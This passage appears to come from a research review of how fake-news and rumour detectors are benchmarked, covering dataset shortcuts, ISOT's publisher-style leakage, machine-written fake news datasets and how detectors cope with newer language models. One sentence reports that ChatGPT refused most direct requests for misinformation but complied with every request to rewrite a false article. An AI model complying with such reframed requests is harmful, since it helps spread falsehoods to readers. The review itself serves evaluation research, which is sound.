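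Wu and Hooi (2022) tested eight detectors, four that read only the text and four that also use how a post spreads. When no event appeared in both the training and test data, all eight detectors' scores fell to between 29% and 45% on the three datasets, and the most elaborate detectors did no better than a simple neural network. So random splits had also exaggerated the differences between detectors. Scores fell least on PHEME, the only one of the three datasets with a separate verdict for each tweet.

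Detectors that look at how a post spreads can also learn a shortcut. The tweets that Twitter16 took from an all-true collection spread quickly and drew relatively few responses, so a detector can learn to recognise that collection from its pattern of retweets and replies. To counter this, Wu and Hooi gave the detector other posts by the same account, which raised accuracy by an average of 14% over the best competing method. But most accounts in Twitter15 post items with only one label, so some of this gain may come from recognising the account. Recognising accounts could be useful on a real platform if their records are stable, but it would not help with a new account.

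In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and non-rumours come from different periods, so for their chronological split Mu and colleagues (2023) sorted each class by date separately and put the newest fifth of each into the test set. BERT did slightly worse than guessing on Twitter16, but lost fewer than four points on Weibo. On PHEME they also left out one event at a time. BERT scored 70.7, close to its 73.7 under the chronological split, so dates seem to matter in PHEME mainly because they separate events.

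BERT saw only the post, whereas a moderator would also look at the replies and at who wrote it. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors that also use comments, user profiles or images. The best one on Twitter15, which models the network of comments, fell from 84% accuracy under a random split to 42% on the newest posts. When trained on the newest posts and tested on the oldest, it reached only 50%. This reversed test should have been easy if rumours had simply become harder to detect. The additional information raised accuracy, but it did not make the detectors robust to unfamiliar rumours.

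### Testing for shortcuts with 40 words

Changing the split requires event names, sources or dates, which many datasets lack. Thibault and colleagues use a test that needs only the texts and their labels. They train a simple classifier whose only input is which of the dataset's 40 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", appear in a text. Nobody can judge whether a claim is true from these words alone, so a score well above guessing means that the dataset contains a shortcut. Twelve of the datasets they examined failed. The table gives the classifier's macro F1 on each, where guessing would score about 50 or slightly less.

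| Short claims | F1 | Longer texts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | 82.2 | BanFakeNews | 91.8 |
| MM-COVID | 77.1 | ISOT | 91.8 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 66.8 | TI-CNN | 89.1 |
| Twitter16 | 66.4 | BenjaminPoliticalNews | 72.2 |
| Twitter15 | 62.2 | Celebrity | 64.0 |
| CoAID | 60.9 | CT-FAN | 62.2 |

In TruthSeeker2023, all 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are false, as are 99.6% of the more than 10,000 that mention Biden. Most tweets that mention Trump are true. A detector trained on this dataset could learn to flag tweets because they name a particular politician, which would be alarming in a content filter during an election.

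A similar test with dates gave more extreme results. Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which indicate roughly when someone posted it. It scored 95.9 on Twitter16 and 85.6 on Twitter15. The Twitter16 score is higher than BERT's under a random split, although the two tests define the classes differently.

LIAR and PHEME passed the keyword test, and FakeNewsNet was not assessed. Passing rules out only the crudest shortcuts. LIAR's statements are so short that many of them will contain few or none of the 40 words, and a larger model can learn patterns that no short list of words captures. The best accuracy on PHEME still fell by about 26 points when Wu and Hooi separated the events.

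### The ISOT audit

ISOT is among the most widely used collections of real and fake news articles, and detectors routinely score above 98% on it. It contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. In a September 2026 audit, Verma examined what produces these scores. He used mostly simple classifiers that give each word a weight, because anyone can see from the weights what the classifier relies on.

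Each article in ISOT comes with a subject field, such as "worldnews" or "left-news". Real articles have two possible subjects and fake articles have six others. A classifier given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000.

Verma removed the subject field, since few researchers would knowingly give it to a detector, and looked for other leaks. With only the title and text, the classifier had an F1 of 0.9935. The name Reuters appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the agency's name and the duplicates as well lowered F1 only to 0.9814.

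The remaining signal was the general style of the articles. Words like "said" and the names of weekdays counted towards "real", because Reuters attributes its statements and dates its reports. "Video", "featured image" and "getty" counted towards "fake", because they are typical of web pages. Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the greatest weight, and F1 was still 0.926. Training on 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933. If the task required checking facts, a classifier would presumably need more than a few hundred examples, and its score would fall further without the most informative words.

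Verma then trained the classifiers on political news and tested them on Reuters' world news and fake articles with other subject labels. The best simple classifier's average precision, which summarises its precision across all thresholds, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Its F1 fell further, from 0.9905 to 0.8067, mainly because only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before. When Verma restored the original proportion, F1 was 0.9427.

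Verma seems to go too far in treating the 5.2-point drop in average precision as a pure loss of discriminating power, because average precision also depends on the proportion of fakes. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the original test set and 0.12 on the new one. AUROC does not depend on that proportion, and it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, which means the classifier ranked a real article above a fake one in about 1.3% of pairs, up from 0.05%. The classifier did get worse, but it still separated the classes well, which is not surprising when the real articles on both sides of the split come from Reuters.

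In the hardest test, Verma trained classifiers on all of ISOT and had them judge 1,267 statements from a different benchmark, LIAR. Their AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as a program that called every statement real. Length may explain part of this failure, since ISOT articles average 415 words and LIAR statements 18. A detector that had learned something valid about articles might still struggle with single sentences. Still, there is no sign that the classifiers learned anything about truth from ISOT that they could use elsewhere.

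### Why the stronger model transferred worse

Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small language model that can use word order and context. It beat the best simple classifier under a random split, with an F1 of 0.9993. When the topics changed, its average precision fell to 0.8711, below the simple classifier's 0.9475, and its AUROC was lower too. It caught almost every fake article, but at its default threshold it also flagged about 77% of the real ones. Its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics was 0.9995, so nothing in its development would have revealed the problem. Four more training runs also scored below the simple classifier.

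To explain this, Verma describes an article as a pair (*s*, *c*), where *s* is the publisher's style and *c* is the content that bears on whether the article is true. Let *y* be the label and *I*(*s*; *y*) the mutual information between style and label, meaning how much the style reveals about the label. In ISOT, this is close to its maximum, since everything in Reuters' style is real. On a platform it would be much lower:

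*I*<sub>bench</sub>(*s*; *y*) ≫ *I*<sub>dep</sub>(*s*; *y*)

ISOT contains no false articles from Reuters and no articles marked as true from the other outlets. A rule based on style and a rule based on truth would therefore give the same answer on every article, so training cannot favour the one based on truth. The model will learn the easier rule, and recognising a house style is much easier than checking facts. A stronger model will do the same, but its greater capacity lets it learn the style in finer detail. DistilBERT may have learned how Reuters writes about American politics in particular, and so failed to recognise Reuters' world news as Reuters'. If so, more data of the same kind or a larger model would not solve the problem, because neither would supply the missing articles.

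This result comes from one small model with one training recipe, so it doesn't establish a general rule. DistilBERT was marginally the best of the three classifiers on LIAR, with an AUROC of 0.569. But anyone choosing a detector by its score on a random split of ISOT would have picked DistilBERT and got a filter that removed most of Reuters' foreign coverage.

### Matching the split to the labels

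ISOT labels articles by publisher, so Verma's result does not automatically apply to datasets such as PHEME, in which someone judged each post. A post-level dataset can contain true and false posts from the same account, which a detector cannot tell apart by source alone. Such a dataset may have other shortcuts, as the event-separated tests on PHEME show, but establishing that it does requires separate evidence.

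In these experiments, the score drops most when the split keeps each labelled unit, such as an event or an outlet, entirely in either the training or the test data. Twitter15 has one verdict per event, and separating the events halved accuracy. NELA has one rating per outlet, and separating the outlets lowered the score much more than separating the years. ISOT also has one label per publisher, but a chronological split reduced average precision only from 0.9995 to 0.9964. Reuters wrote in much the same style in 2017 as in 2016, whereas the rumours on Twitter had changed completely.

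This complicates the advice from Mu and colleagues that researchers should always evaluate rumour detectors with chronological splits. They suggest that BERT's performance fell so little on Weibo because the dataset is larger. Another possibility is that Weibo's non-rumours come from Chinese media, whose style BERT could recognise in later posts too. The data does not show which explanation is right. If it is the second, a detector can still rely on style under a chronological split of Weibo, and so look robust.

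### Better splits and broader data

These problems could be an argument for better benchmarks rather than against benchmarks in general. If small datasets with few outlets reward shortcuts, researchers could collect articles from many outlets and hold out whole categories of them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) did this in *Yesterday's News* with misinfo-general, a collection of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, published between 2017 and 2022. They removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves. The labels, like NELA's, follow Media Bias/Fact Check's publisher ratings.

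The researchers tested how well DeBERTa, a language model, generalises along six axes. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. "Familiar" articles resemble the training data, and "unfamiliar" ones come from the held-out category.

| Axis | Held out of training | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
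| Event | the COVID-19 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | the smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | the least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Political bias | left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| | right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Misinformation type | conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| | "questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The detector scored just as well on articles about a pandemic that was absent from its training data, presumably because known publishers wrote about it in their usual way. Its score fell sharply on publishers with unfamiliar political leanings. A platform that trained such a detector mainly on left-leaning and centrist publishers would get poor results on right-leaning ones, whether reliable or not, and a single overall score would not show this.

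Training on a wider range of publishers does help. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained DeBERTa on only the most prolific publisher in each class, the gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5, although the training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles. When they trained it to name an article's publisher, its coefficient was only 0.18. Recognising publishers therefore cannot explain all of its success at judging reliability, whereas it could have explained nearly all of the success in the earlier NELA tests.

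Fixing the benchmark lowers scores considerably. Even on familiar articles, DeBERTa reached only 0.46, with an F1 of 0.86 on reliable articles and 0.57 on unreliable ones. This result is more useful to a platform than 99% on ISOT. A separated split also compares detectors more fairly, and a platform that mostly deals with new events or new outlets can choose the split that imitates them. Used this way, a held-out score can support premise 2 for human-written news, at least for the tested kinds of change.

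Changing how the data are split does not fix the labels, however. In misinfo-general, an accurate weather report from an unreliable publisher counts as unreliable, so the benchmark measures how well a detector predicts a publisher's reputation. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge this, but assume that a detector that works on unfamiliar articles under publisher labels will also work under article labels. That is plausible but needs its own test. Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same outlet, for instance by including ones it later retracted or corrected, so that house style would not reveal the label. Those articles would mostly contain honest mistakes, though, which may not read like deliberate fabrications.

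A held-out split can test a detector only on differences that the dataset contains. Newer benchmarks such as *LiveFact* (2026), which includes a snapshot from December 2025, cover recent events, but new items can differ in other ways too. None of the six axes of misinfo-general separates human writers from language models, so a detector could do well on all six without being tested on any article known to be machine-written.

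## Whether detectors trained on human writing recognise machine-written fake news

Testing premise 3 requires machine-written articles with known labels. GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++ provide them. Su, Zhuo and colleagues made both datasets with ChatGPT in 2023, and researchers still used them in 2026.

### How ChatGPT extended FakeNewsNet

The researchers kept the FakeNewsNet articles that had both a title and a short description. For the fake class, they gave ChatGPT the title and description of a human-written fake and told it to fabricate an article from them. For example, ChatGPT turned the celebrity story "Kim & Kanye Install At-Home Panic Room After Paris Robbery" into an article about a home spa and panic room. A plain request for a fake news article had produced texts quite unlike the originals. On MAUVE, a measure of the similarity between two collections of text, the GossipCop texts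 scored 1.2% with the plain request and 71.8% when ChatGPT was given titles and descriptions.

For the real class, ChatGPT paraphrased articles that FakeNewsNet labels real. Su, Cardie and Nakov, who used the data in a second study two months later, give these class sizes:

| | Human-written real | Machine-written real | Human-written fake | Machine-written fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 8,168 | 4,169 | 4,084 | 4,084 |
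| PolitiFact++ | 194 | 132 | 97 | 97 |

(The first paper lists only 4,169 human-written real articles for GossipCop++. Its overall accuracies fit 8,168, so it probably swapped the two figures.)

No fact-checker rated the new articles. A machine-written article counts as fake if the prompt asked for a fake one, and as real if ChatGPT was paraphrasing an article labelled real. Either label can be wrong about individual statements. The panic room article mentions the robbery in Paris, which did happen. A paraphrase can also introduce an error into a true story. Two of the researchers compared 200 paraphrases with their originals, but they rated readability, credibility and style, so they could easily have missed a changed date.

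In *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase 10,083 Urdu headlines. They examined the 712 paraphrases that differed most in length from the originals and found that GPT-4o had added information in 403 of them. They then rewrote their prompts and checked every paraphrase of a true item by hand.

### When every machine-written training article is fake

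In the first study, Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained ten detectors, using five language models in two sizes each. The training data contained human-written real news, human-written fakes and fakes written by ChatGPT, but no real news written by ChatGPT. The table shows the range across the ten detectors.

| Class | Correct on GossipCop++ | Correct on PolitiFact++ |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written real | 80–93% | 30–91% |
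| Human-written fake | 56–78% | 30–68% |
| Machine-written fake | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| Machine-written real | 24–58% | 26–60% |

The detectors caught nearly all the machine-written fakes, but they also flagged a large share of the true news that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The larger version of RoBERTa flagged 76% of these paraphrases on GossipCop++, compared with 19% of the human-written real articles. Every ChatGPT article in its training data was fake, so it could identify those fakes just by recognising ChatGPT's writing.

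Results from a simpler classifier support this explanation. The researchers trained a logistic regression on properties of each text, such as punctuation, word length and emotional language. When they removed the features that differed between human-written and machine-written fakes, recall on machine-written fakes fell from 95.8% to 86.5%, while recall on human-written fakes rose from 47.3% to 53.9%. The classifier also became worse at recognising human-written real news.

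The near-perfect recall is therefore little evidence for or against premise 3. These detectors were trained on thousands of fakes that the same model generated from the same kind of prompt, whereas the platform's detector was trained only on human writing.

### How the mix of classes changes the score

An overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by class size. In the first study, the smaller version of DeBERTa had these results on PolitiFact++:

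- human-written real: 175 of 194 correct (90.21%)
- human-written fake: 42 of 97 correct (43.30%)
- machine-written fake: 97 of 97 correct (100%)

Half the articles are human-written real ones and each kind of fake makes up a quarter, so the overall accuracy is

0.50 × 90.21 + 0.25 × 43.30 + 0.25 × 100 = 80.93%.

This figure is respectable even though the detector misses more than half of the human-written fakes. It also leaves out machine-written real news, which the detector classified correctly only 39.18% of the time. The next table keeps all four class accuracies fixed and changes only the test set.

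| Test set | Human-written real | Machine-written real | Human-written fake | Machine-written fake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 80.9% |
| All fakes machine-written | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95.1% |
| Nine in ten fakes human-written | 50% | 0% | 45% | 5% | 69.6% |
| Four equal classes | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 68.2% |
| Real news by machines, fakes by people | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 41.2% |

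The same detector can therefore score 95% or do worse than chance. The last row is an extreme case, but a platform would come close to it if newsrooms polished their articles with language models while people still wrote most rumours themselves. The class accuracies are also approximate, because with 97 articles the figure for human-written fakes has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

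### Varying who wrote the training data

In the second study, Su, Cardie and Nakov trained the same ten kinds of detector on GossipCop++ and varied the share of machine-written articles in each class. Half the training articles were always real and half were fake. The table gives the percentage of each class that the larger RoBERTa classified correctly.

The column "Authorship alone", calculated for this report, shows how much of the training data a rule could classify correctly using only whether a person or ChatGPT wrote each article.

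| Real training news | Fake training news | Authorship alone | Human-written real | Machine-written real | Human-written fake | Machine-written fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all human | all human | 50% | 84 | 80 | 78 | 85 |
| all human | half machine | 75% | 81 | 19 | 75 | 100 |
| all human | all machine | 100% | 98 | 20 | 12 | 100 |
| half machine | all human | 75% | 76 | 97 | 80 | 20 |
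| half machine | half machine | 50% | 67 | 87 | 84 | 99 |
| all machine | all human | 100% | 29 | 95 | 92 | 4 |
| all machine | all machine | 50% | 85 | 86 | 44 | 100 |

RoBERTa caught only 20.44% of machine-written fakes when it was trained on data in which ChatGPT wrote half the real news and people wrote all the fakes. Out of every 100 training articles, 50 were human-written fakes, 25 were human-written real news and 25 were machine-written real news. Labelling every machine-written article real and every human-written article fake would be correct for 75 of them, including all the machine-written ones. A detector that has learned this rule will treat a ChatGPT fake as real news. The other nine detectors caught between 13% and 27% of the machine-written fakes, so the failure was not limited to RoBERTa.

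Adding machine-written text to only one class thus lets detectors use authorship as a shortcut, and the direction of the error depends on the class. The first study had machine-written text only among the fakes, and its detectors flagged true paraphrases as fake. RoBERTa used more than authorship, however. In the 20.44% case, it flagged only 3% of the machine-written real articles, so it could still distinguish them from machine-written fakes to some extent.

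### The evidence for premise 3

The first row of the table is the closest thing here to a direct test of premise 3. The training data contained only human writing, so a detector could not learn to separate fake from real news by whether a person or a machine wrote it. What the detectors learned from human writing carried over fairly well to ChatGPT's. RoBERTa caught 85% of the machine-written fakes and recognised 80% of the machine-written real news. The ten detectors caught between 58% and 85% of the machine-written fakes, and eight of them caught a larger share of these than of the human-written ones.

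The detectors may have learned the subject matter, though. ChatGPT wrote its fakes from the titles and descriptions of human-written fakes, and its real articles from human-written real ones, so the celebrities and events stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues had found that words like "jennifer" and "awards" are strong predictors of the labels in FakeNewsNet. A detector that relied on such words would also pass this test, but it couldn't judge a machine-written story about anyone else.

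Results are worse on other subjects. Su, Cardie and Nakov tested the GossipCop++ detectors on the political articles in PolitiFact++. RoBERTa, trained on human writing alone, still caught 78% of the machine-written fakes, but it also flagged 69% of the human-written real news as fake, which is too much for a platform to use it as a filter. Article length may be part of the reason, since the human-written real articles in PolitiFact++ are on average about ten times as long as the human-written fakes.

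Training only on machine-written news transferred less well. RoBERTa trained this way caught almost every machine-written fake but only 44% of the human-written ones. The researchers suggest that real and fake news may be easier to tell apart when a machine wrote both. In this dataset, that could be a side effect of how they produced the articles. ChatGPT invented each fake article from a title and a description but paraphrased a whole article for each real one, and the fakes were shorter.

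Both studies also tried to fix this by including machine-written articles in both the real and fake classes. After Su, Zhuo and colleagues added paraphrased real news to the training data, the larger RoBERTa correctly classified 91% of such paraphrases on GossipCop++ as real, up from 24%, and caught more human-written fakes. They report the improvement only for those two classes. In the second study, RoBERTa's accuracy on human-written real news falls from 81% to 67% between the second and fifth rows of the table, so it wrongly flags more real articles as fake.

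### Rewriting that hides falsehoods

Other experiments suggest that language models make falsehoods harder to detect. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite news in the styles of CNN and tabloids. The F1 scores of the ten trained detectors fell by 9 to 15 points on PolitiFact, by 13 to 32 on LUN (which combines reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda), and by only 3 to 6 on GossipCop. The drop on GossipCop may be smaller because detectors trained on it rely heavily on names and topics, which rewriting leaves in place.

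Wu and colleagues also built SheepDog, a detector trained to give the same verdict on versions of each article written in different styles. On the rewritten LUN articles, RoBERTa had an F1 of 52, while SheepDog, which builds on RoBERTa, reached 86. Without the restyled training articles, SheepDog scored only 53. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from the added variety of style, which is good evidence that RoBERTa had depended on style.

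Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, had ChatGPT and other models produce new versions of human-written falsehoods. The models paraphrased an article, rewrote it in a "serious, calm and informative" style, or wrote a news story from its opening sentences. The detectors were language models given only an instruction, with no training on labelled news. The table shows the percentage of fakes that GPT-4 caught when it had to reason before answering. ChatGPT wrote the new versions used in these tests.

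| Source of the falsehoods | Human-written | Paraphrased | Rewritten | Written from opening sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 62.6 | 56.0 | 53.6 | 41.6 |
| GossipCop | 26.3 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| CoAID (COVID-19) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 52.7 |

GPT-4 detected fewer of the PolitiFact fakes in every machine-written version than in the human-written originals. On GossipCop the differences were small, and it detected slightly more in one version. Ten people recruited online recognised 40.7% of the human-written PolitiFact fakes, 24.2% of the rewritten ones and 21.4% of those that ChatGPT had written from the opening sentences.

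These tests contained no real news, so they measured only recall. A calm, serious style may have made GPT-4 less likely to label any article fake, in which case it would also have flagged fewer true articles. Or the style may have made GPT-4 worse at telling fake articles from true ones. Recall alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Rewriting is still a realistic threat, partly because ChatGPT complied with all 100 requests to rewrite a false article, compared with 5 of 100 direct requests for misinformation.

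Plain paraphrasing reduces detectors' performance less. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) tested 17 detectors on human-written items about COVID-19 and on paraphrases of them. BERT's F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.922 on a GPT model's paraphrases, to 0.902 on Llama's and to 0.877 on those of Pegasus, an older and much smaller language model. On LIAR, with all six truth ratings, paraphrasing had no consistent effect. BERT's F1 was only 0.232 on the original statements, so it could not fall much further. The paper's conclusion that paraphrased fakes are harder to detect therefore rests on the COVID-19 data.

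*Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to contradicting the human-only result. Detectors based on smaller language models often classified machine-written fakes as real, especially one detector that had already been trained on human-written fakes. All the detectors improved when the researchers left human-written fakes out of the training data. If people wrote most of the real articles, the authorship shortcut would produce this improvement, because detectors could then identify fakes just by recognising machine-written text.

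### Why the results differ

The 2023 studies all used ChatGPT or GPT-3.5, the model behind it at the time, so the choice of generator cannot explain why their results disagree. The studies differ in their detectors' training data, their instructions to the generator and their test data.

| Study | What the detector learned from | What the generator had to do | What the test contained |
|---|---|---|---|
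| Su, Zhuo and colleagues | human-written news and ChatGPT fakes | invent a fake from a title and description | all four classes |
| Su, Cardie and Nakov, first row | human-written news only | the same | all four classes |
| Wu and colleagues | human-written news only, for the trained detectors | imitate CNN or a tabloid | restyled real and fake articles |
| Chen and Shu | no labelled news | paraphrase, rewrite or expand a falsehood | fakes only |

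The prompt given to the generator probably matters most for the platform. Asking ChatGPT for "fake news" about a celebrity will probably produce text that reads like celebrity fake news, which a detector trained on human examples has a fair chance of catching. Asking for the same falsehood in the style of CNN removes many of the signs that the detector learned. Both research groups used human-written training data and the same family of generator, so their results are compatible. Premise 3 can hold for a propagandist who uses a basic prompt but fail if they add a few words about style.

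In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of rewriting from the effect of a shortcut. They used 16 datasets, including PolitiFact, GossipCop, Twitter15 and PHEME, and had Llama 3 rewrite the texts with a chosen feature, such as a positive or negative tone. They then linked the feature to the label in training, for example by making most fake items negative and most real items positive, and reversed the link in the test.

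DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 19.2% when the feature was sentiment, and to 6.4% when it was simple or complex vocabulary. Guessing would do better on balanced data, so DeBERTa must have followed the feature even when the rest of the text pointed to the opposite label. Accuracy changed only slightly when the researchers rewrote the texts without linking the feature to the label. Rewriting therefore did little harm unless the detector could learn a misleading rule from it, and the second Su study shows the same pattern.

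The reversal is artificial, but the link between authorship and truth could change in practice. If propagandists adopt language models before newsrooms do, machine-written text will mostly be false at first, and a detector that flags it will seem accurate. Its false positives will increase as journalists start using the same tools.

Wan and colleagues also found that language models given only instructions were hardly affected. Under ordinary rewriting, Mistral's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 52.6% and Llama 3's from 58.8% to 54.8%, though neither model was very accurate to begin with. In the CNN and tabloid test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 as a detector lost 27 points of F1 on PolitiFact, more than any of the trained detectors. Prompted models don't learn a dataset's shortcuts, but tone can still affect their verdicts.

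### Detectors with three or four classes

One response is to make detectors predict authorship as well as truth. *Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models* (Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, 2025) uses three classes: real news, human-written fakes and machine-written fakes. Testers can then see which kind of fake a detector misses. But machine-written real news has no separate class, so even high accuracy on all three doesn't show whether the detector would flag a journalist's AI-assisted report.

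Ali and colleagues included all four classes by having GPT-4o paraphrase every item, true or false, in four Urdu datasets of headlines and articles. Each human-written item has a machine-written counterpart with the same veracity label, so authorship does not predict veracity. They set aside the test items before generating the paraphrases, so neither version of a test item could appear in training.

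Their baseline was a single XLM-RoBERTa model that predicted one of the four classes. They compared it with a pair of such models, one for authorship and one for truth, whose combined predictions give the class. The pair was more accurate on all four datasets, with the largest gain on the smallest dataset, where accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The pair is also more practical because a platform can act on the prediction about truth and ignore the one about authorship.

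A four-class benchmark can remove the link between authorship and truth and still let a detector score well by relying on text length. In the largest headline dataset, fake items average about 59 tokens and true ones 19. A pair of models trained on these headlines labelled almost all the full-length articles in two other datasets as fake, apparently because they were long. The authorship model still worked well on the same articles, so the failure was in classifying truth.

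### LIFE and its test of generalisation

In *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose LIFE, a three-step detector based on how predictable an article is to a language model that has been told to write fake news.

First, LIFE looks for the sentences that matter most. A BERT classifier estimates the log-odds that article *x* is fake:

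ℓ(*x*) = log [*p*(fake | *x*) / *p*(real | *x*)]

LIFE then blanks out one sentence at a time, measures how much ℓ changes, and keeps the ten sentences whose removal changes ℓ most in either direction.

Second, LIFE gives Llama 2 an instruction to rewrite the news as fake, followed by these sentences, and records the probability *p*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>) that Llama 2 assigns to each token already in the text. The researchers summarise a text of *N* tokens by the average

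(1/*N*) Σ −log *p*(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>),

which is low when the wording is predictable. Machine-written fakes tended to have lower values than machine-written real articles. In the third step, a small neural network uses the whole sequence of probabilities to decide whether the article is real or fake.

LIFE was 93.7% accurate on the machine-written half of GossipCop++, compared with 90.8% for SheepDog, the next best detector. On PolitiFact++, LIFE led by 90.0% to 88.3%, but the test set contains only about 46 machine-written articles, a fifth of the dataset's 229, so the lead amounts to less than one article.

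LIFE is trained on machine-written news, so these scores don't test premise 3. They may not show that LIFE detects falsehood either. ChatGPT invented the fakes freely but had to preserve the content of a human-written article when it paraphrased real news. Freely invented text is probably more predictable to a language model than a paraphrase full of someone else's names and details, so LIFE could be detecting invention from a short prompt. However, LIFE did worse without the instruction to write fake news, which counts against this being the whole explanation. A cleaner test would have ChatGPT write both the true and the false articles from notes of the same length.

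To test whether LIFE generalises to other generators, the researchers produced three more datasets by the GossipCop++ method. LIFE's accuracy was 94.5% with GPT-Neo as the generator, 91.6% with GPT-J and 94.8% with Llama 2. The researchers describe splitting each dataset 80:20 into training and test articles, so they appear to have retrained LIFE for each generator. If so, the results show that LIFE can be trained to detect fakes from each of these models, but not that a detector trained on one model's fakes will catch another's. The Llama 2 dataset is also a favourable case, because the same model wrote the articles and supplied the probabilities that LIFE uses.

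The generators' age also limits the result. The next table shows roughly how long each model had been public when the study using it first appeared or, for the Urdu study and LIFE, was published at a conference.

| Study | Date | Generators and their age |
|---|---|---|
| Su, Zhuo and colleagues | September 2023 | ChatGPT (10 months) |
| Chen and Shu | September 2023 | ChatGPT (10 months), Vicuna (6 months), Llama 2 (2 months) |
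| Wu and colleagues | October 2023 | GPT-3.5 (11 months) |
| Su, Cardie and Nakov | November 2023 | ChatGPT (1 year) |
| Sun and colleagues | March 2024 | GPT-4 (1 year) |
| Das and Dodge | January 2025 | Pegasus (5 years), GPT and Llama models |
| Wan and colleagues | June 2025 | Llama 3 8B (14 months) |
| Ali and colleagues | July 2025 | GPT-4o (14 months) |
| Wang, Yin and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-Neo and GPT-J (about 5 years), Llama 2 (almost 3 years); older datasets from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (3 years or more) |

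The early studies used generators that were current or nearly current at the time. The most recent study tested generalisation on two models that predate ChatGPT and a third from 2023. GPT-4o, the newest generator in the table, was more than two and a half years old by December 2026.

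## What changes when a newer language model does the writing

The newest generator in those fake news studies dates from 2024, so they cannot test premise 4, that what holds for one generator holds for its successors. The cleanest measurements of what happens when the generator changes come from authorship studies, which test whether a detector still recognises machine writing when a newer model produces it. These studies mostly use scientific abstracts, essays and stories, and only some include news.

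This evidence bears indirectly on fake news detectors. It shows how much a model's wording changes between versions, and a style-based detector relies entirely on wording. But a fake news detector has to separate true articles from false ones written by the same model, and a new version may word both kinds differently without removing the difference between them. A collapse in accuracy on an authorship test is therefore a good reason to retest a fake news detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector has failed.

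### 4,000 abstracts and 23 model versions

The most controlled test appeared in October 2026, in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026). Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. Each version reduced an abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba's Qwen models, with dates ranging from June 2023 to August 2026.

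The researchers trained RoBERTa models to tell the originals from the rewrites. They kept all texts based on the same paper on one side of the train-test split, so no detector was tested on a paper from its training data. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written abstracts from papers that were not in any detector's training data.

Their four maintenance scenarios differ only in which versions supplied the rewrites for training.

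| Scenario | Training rewrites | Situation it imitates | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | the version under test | an ideal detector | median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | that version and the company's earlier ones | retraining as soon as a model comes out | median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | the company's earlier versions | a new model arrives before anyone has retrained | above 85% for 18 of 20 versions |
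| Frozen | the company's earliest version in the study | a detector that nobody updates | from under 1% to over 85%, depending on the version |

A platform will usually be in the "past versions only" position, because people start using a new model before anyone has collected its output for training. This did little harm for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, with a median recall of 95.4%. For the other two, recall was 26.6% (GPT-5) and 3.8% (Muse-Glimmer). Muse-Glimmer is the first model in a new Meta family. Anyone can download its weights, so Meta cannot cut off a propagandist who runs it on their own computer.

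The decline was sudden. A platform that retested its detector on each new OpenAI version would have seen recall above 85% on all five versions from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, then 26.6% on GPT-5. Recall was 99.2% on Meta's Llama 4, the version just before Muse-Glimmer.

A detector frozen at GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward, which is lower than the 1% of human-written abstracts it flagged. But a detector frozen at Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, from August 2026.

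Training only on the latest models doesn't work either. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Old text stays online and people can keep using old open-weight models, so a detector has to recognize text from old models as well as new ones.

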